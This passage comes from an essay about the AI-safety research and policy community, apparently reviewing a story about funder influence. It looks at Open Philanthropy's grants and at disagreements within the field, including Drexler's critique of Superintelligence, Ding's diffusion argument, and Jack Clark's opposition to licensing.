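RAND confirmed the email. Its spokesperson said that the plan was not yet final and that strict rules prevent any funder from influencing RAND's conclusions. CSET said that it chooses its own projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasize harms that AI already causes. The Center for a New American Security said it takes no institutional positions. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said many of its grantees do not particularly share its concern about catastrophe.

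RAND's answer about drafts is less convincing because Alstott had already shared this one with dozens of congressional staff. Any think tank would give the other replies, but they can be partly checked, since CSET's publications are public and anyone can count how many deal with present harms. The story also provides little evidence about descent from FHI. Alstott is not known to have worked there, and the critics object to a donor with many grantees, which they could do just as well if FHI had never existed.

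Licensing is also a poor example of a party line. In June 2023 Jack Clark of Anthropic, a co-author of the malicious-use report, publicly opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners". Given Anthropic's close ties to Open Philanthropy, if the network could impose a policy on its members, it probably would have done so there.

Campos and Schiff describe a deeper split between the early members of MIRI and FHI, who thought AI would become powerful suddenly and be extremely hard to make safe, and a later group around effective altruism, who expected slower progress and more chances to learn. Some people now want to pause development until researchers find a way to make AI safe, while others want to use advanced models to automate safety research. They also disagree about whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have reduced the danger or have done most to increase it.

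Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 is still controversial. Critics within the field say it helped speed up a technology they fear. Defenders say OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's attention to safety. Grantees also criticize their funders. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the fashion for one kind of technical research "misguided" and blamed it on Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers associated with them.

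FHI had its own dissenters. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, joined in 2011 and came to doubt the picture of AI in *Superintelligence*. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which FHI published, he argued that most tasks do not need a single system that pursues its own goals. He thought companies would more naturally build many separate AI services, such as one to design a circuit and another to test it, and that these could provide most of the benefits with less risk of losing control. If he is right, governments should worry less about who builds the first superintelligent agent and more about what people do with a large collection of powerful tools.

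Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain more from spreading a technology than from being the first to invent it, which challenges another of the institute's assumptions. FHI's staff also disagreed about its leadership. Some disapproved of Bostrom's 2023 apology, which one former colleague described to Ough as insensitive. Ord was reportedly one of the few people at Trajan House reluctant to get involved with Sam Bankman-Fried.

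A strict monoculture would be unlikely to produce these disagreements, but most of them are about how to handle a danger that both sides consider urgent. Drexler doubted the standard account of how AI could escape control but still thought superintelligence deserved years of study. Researchers at the AI Now Institute would be more likely to question whether superintelligence should take priority over the discrimination and surveillance that people already face. Ding comes closest to that kind of challenge among FHI's former staff, and he did so as a professor at an American university with a career outside FHI's circle.
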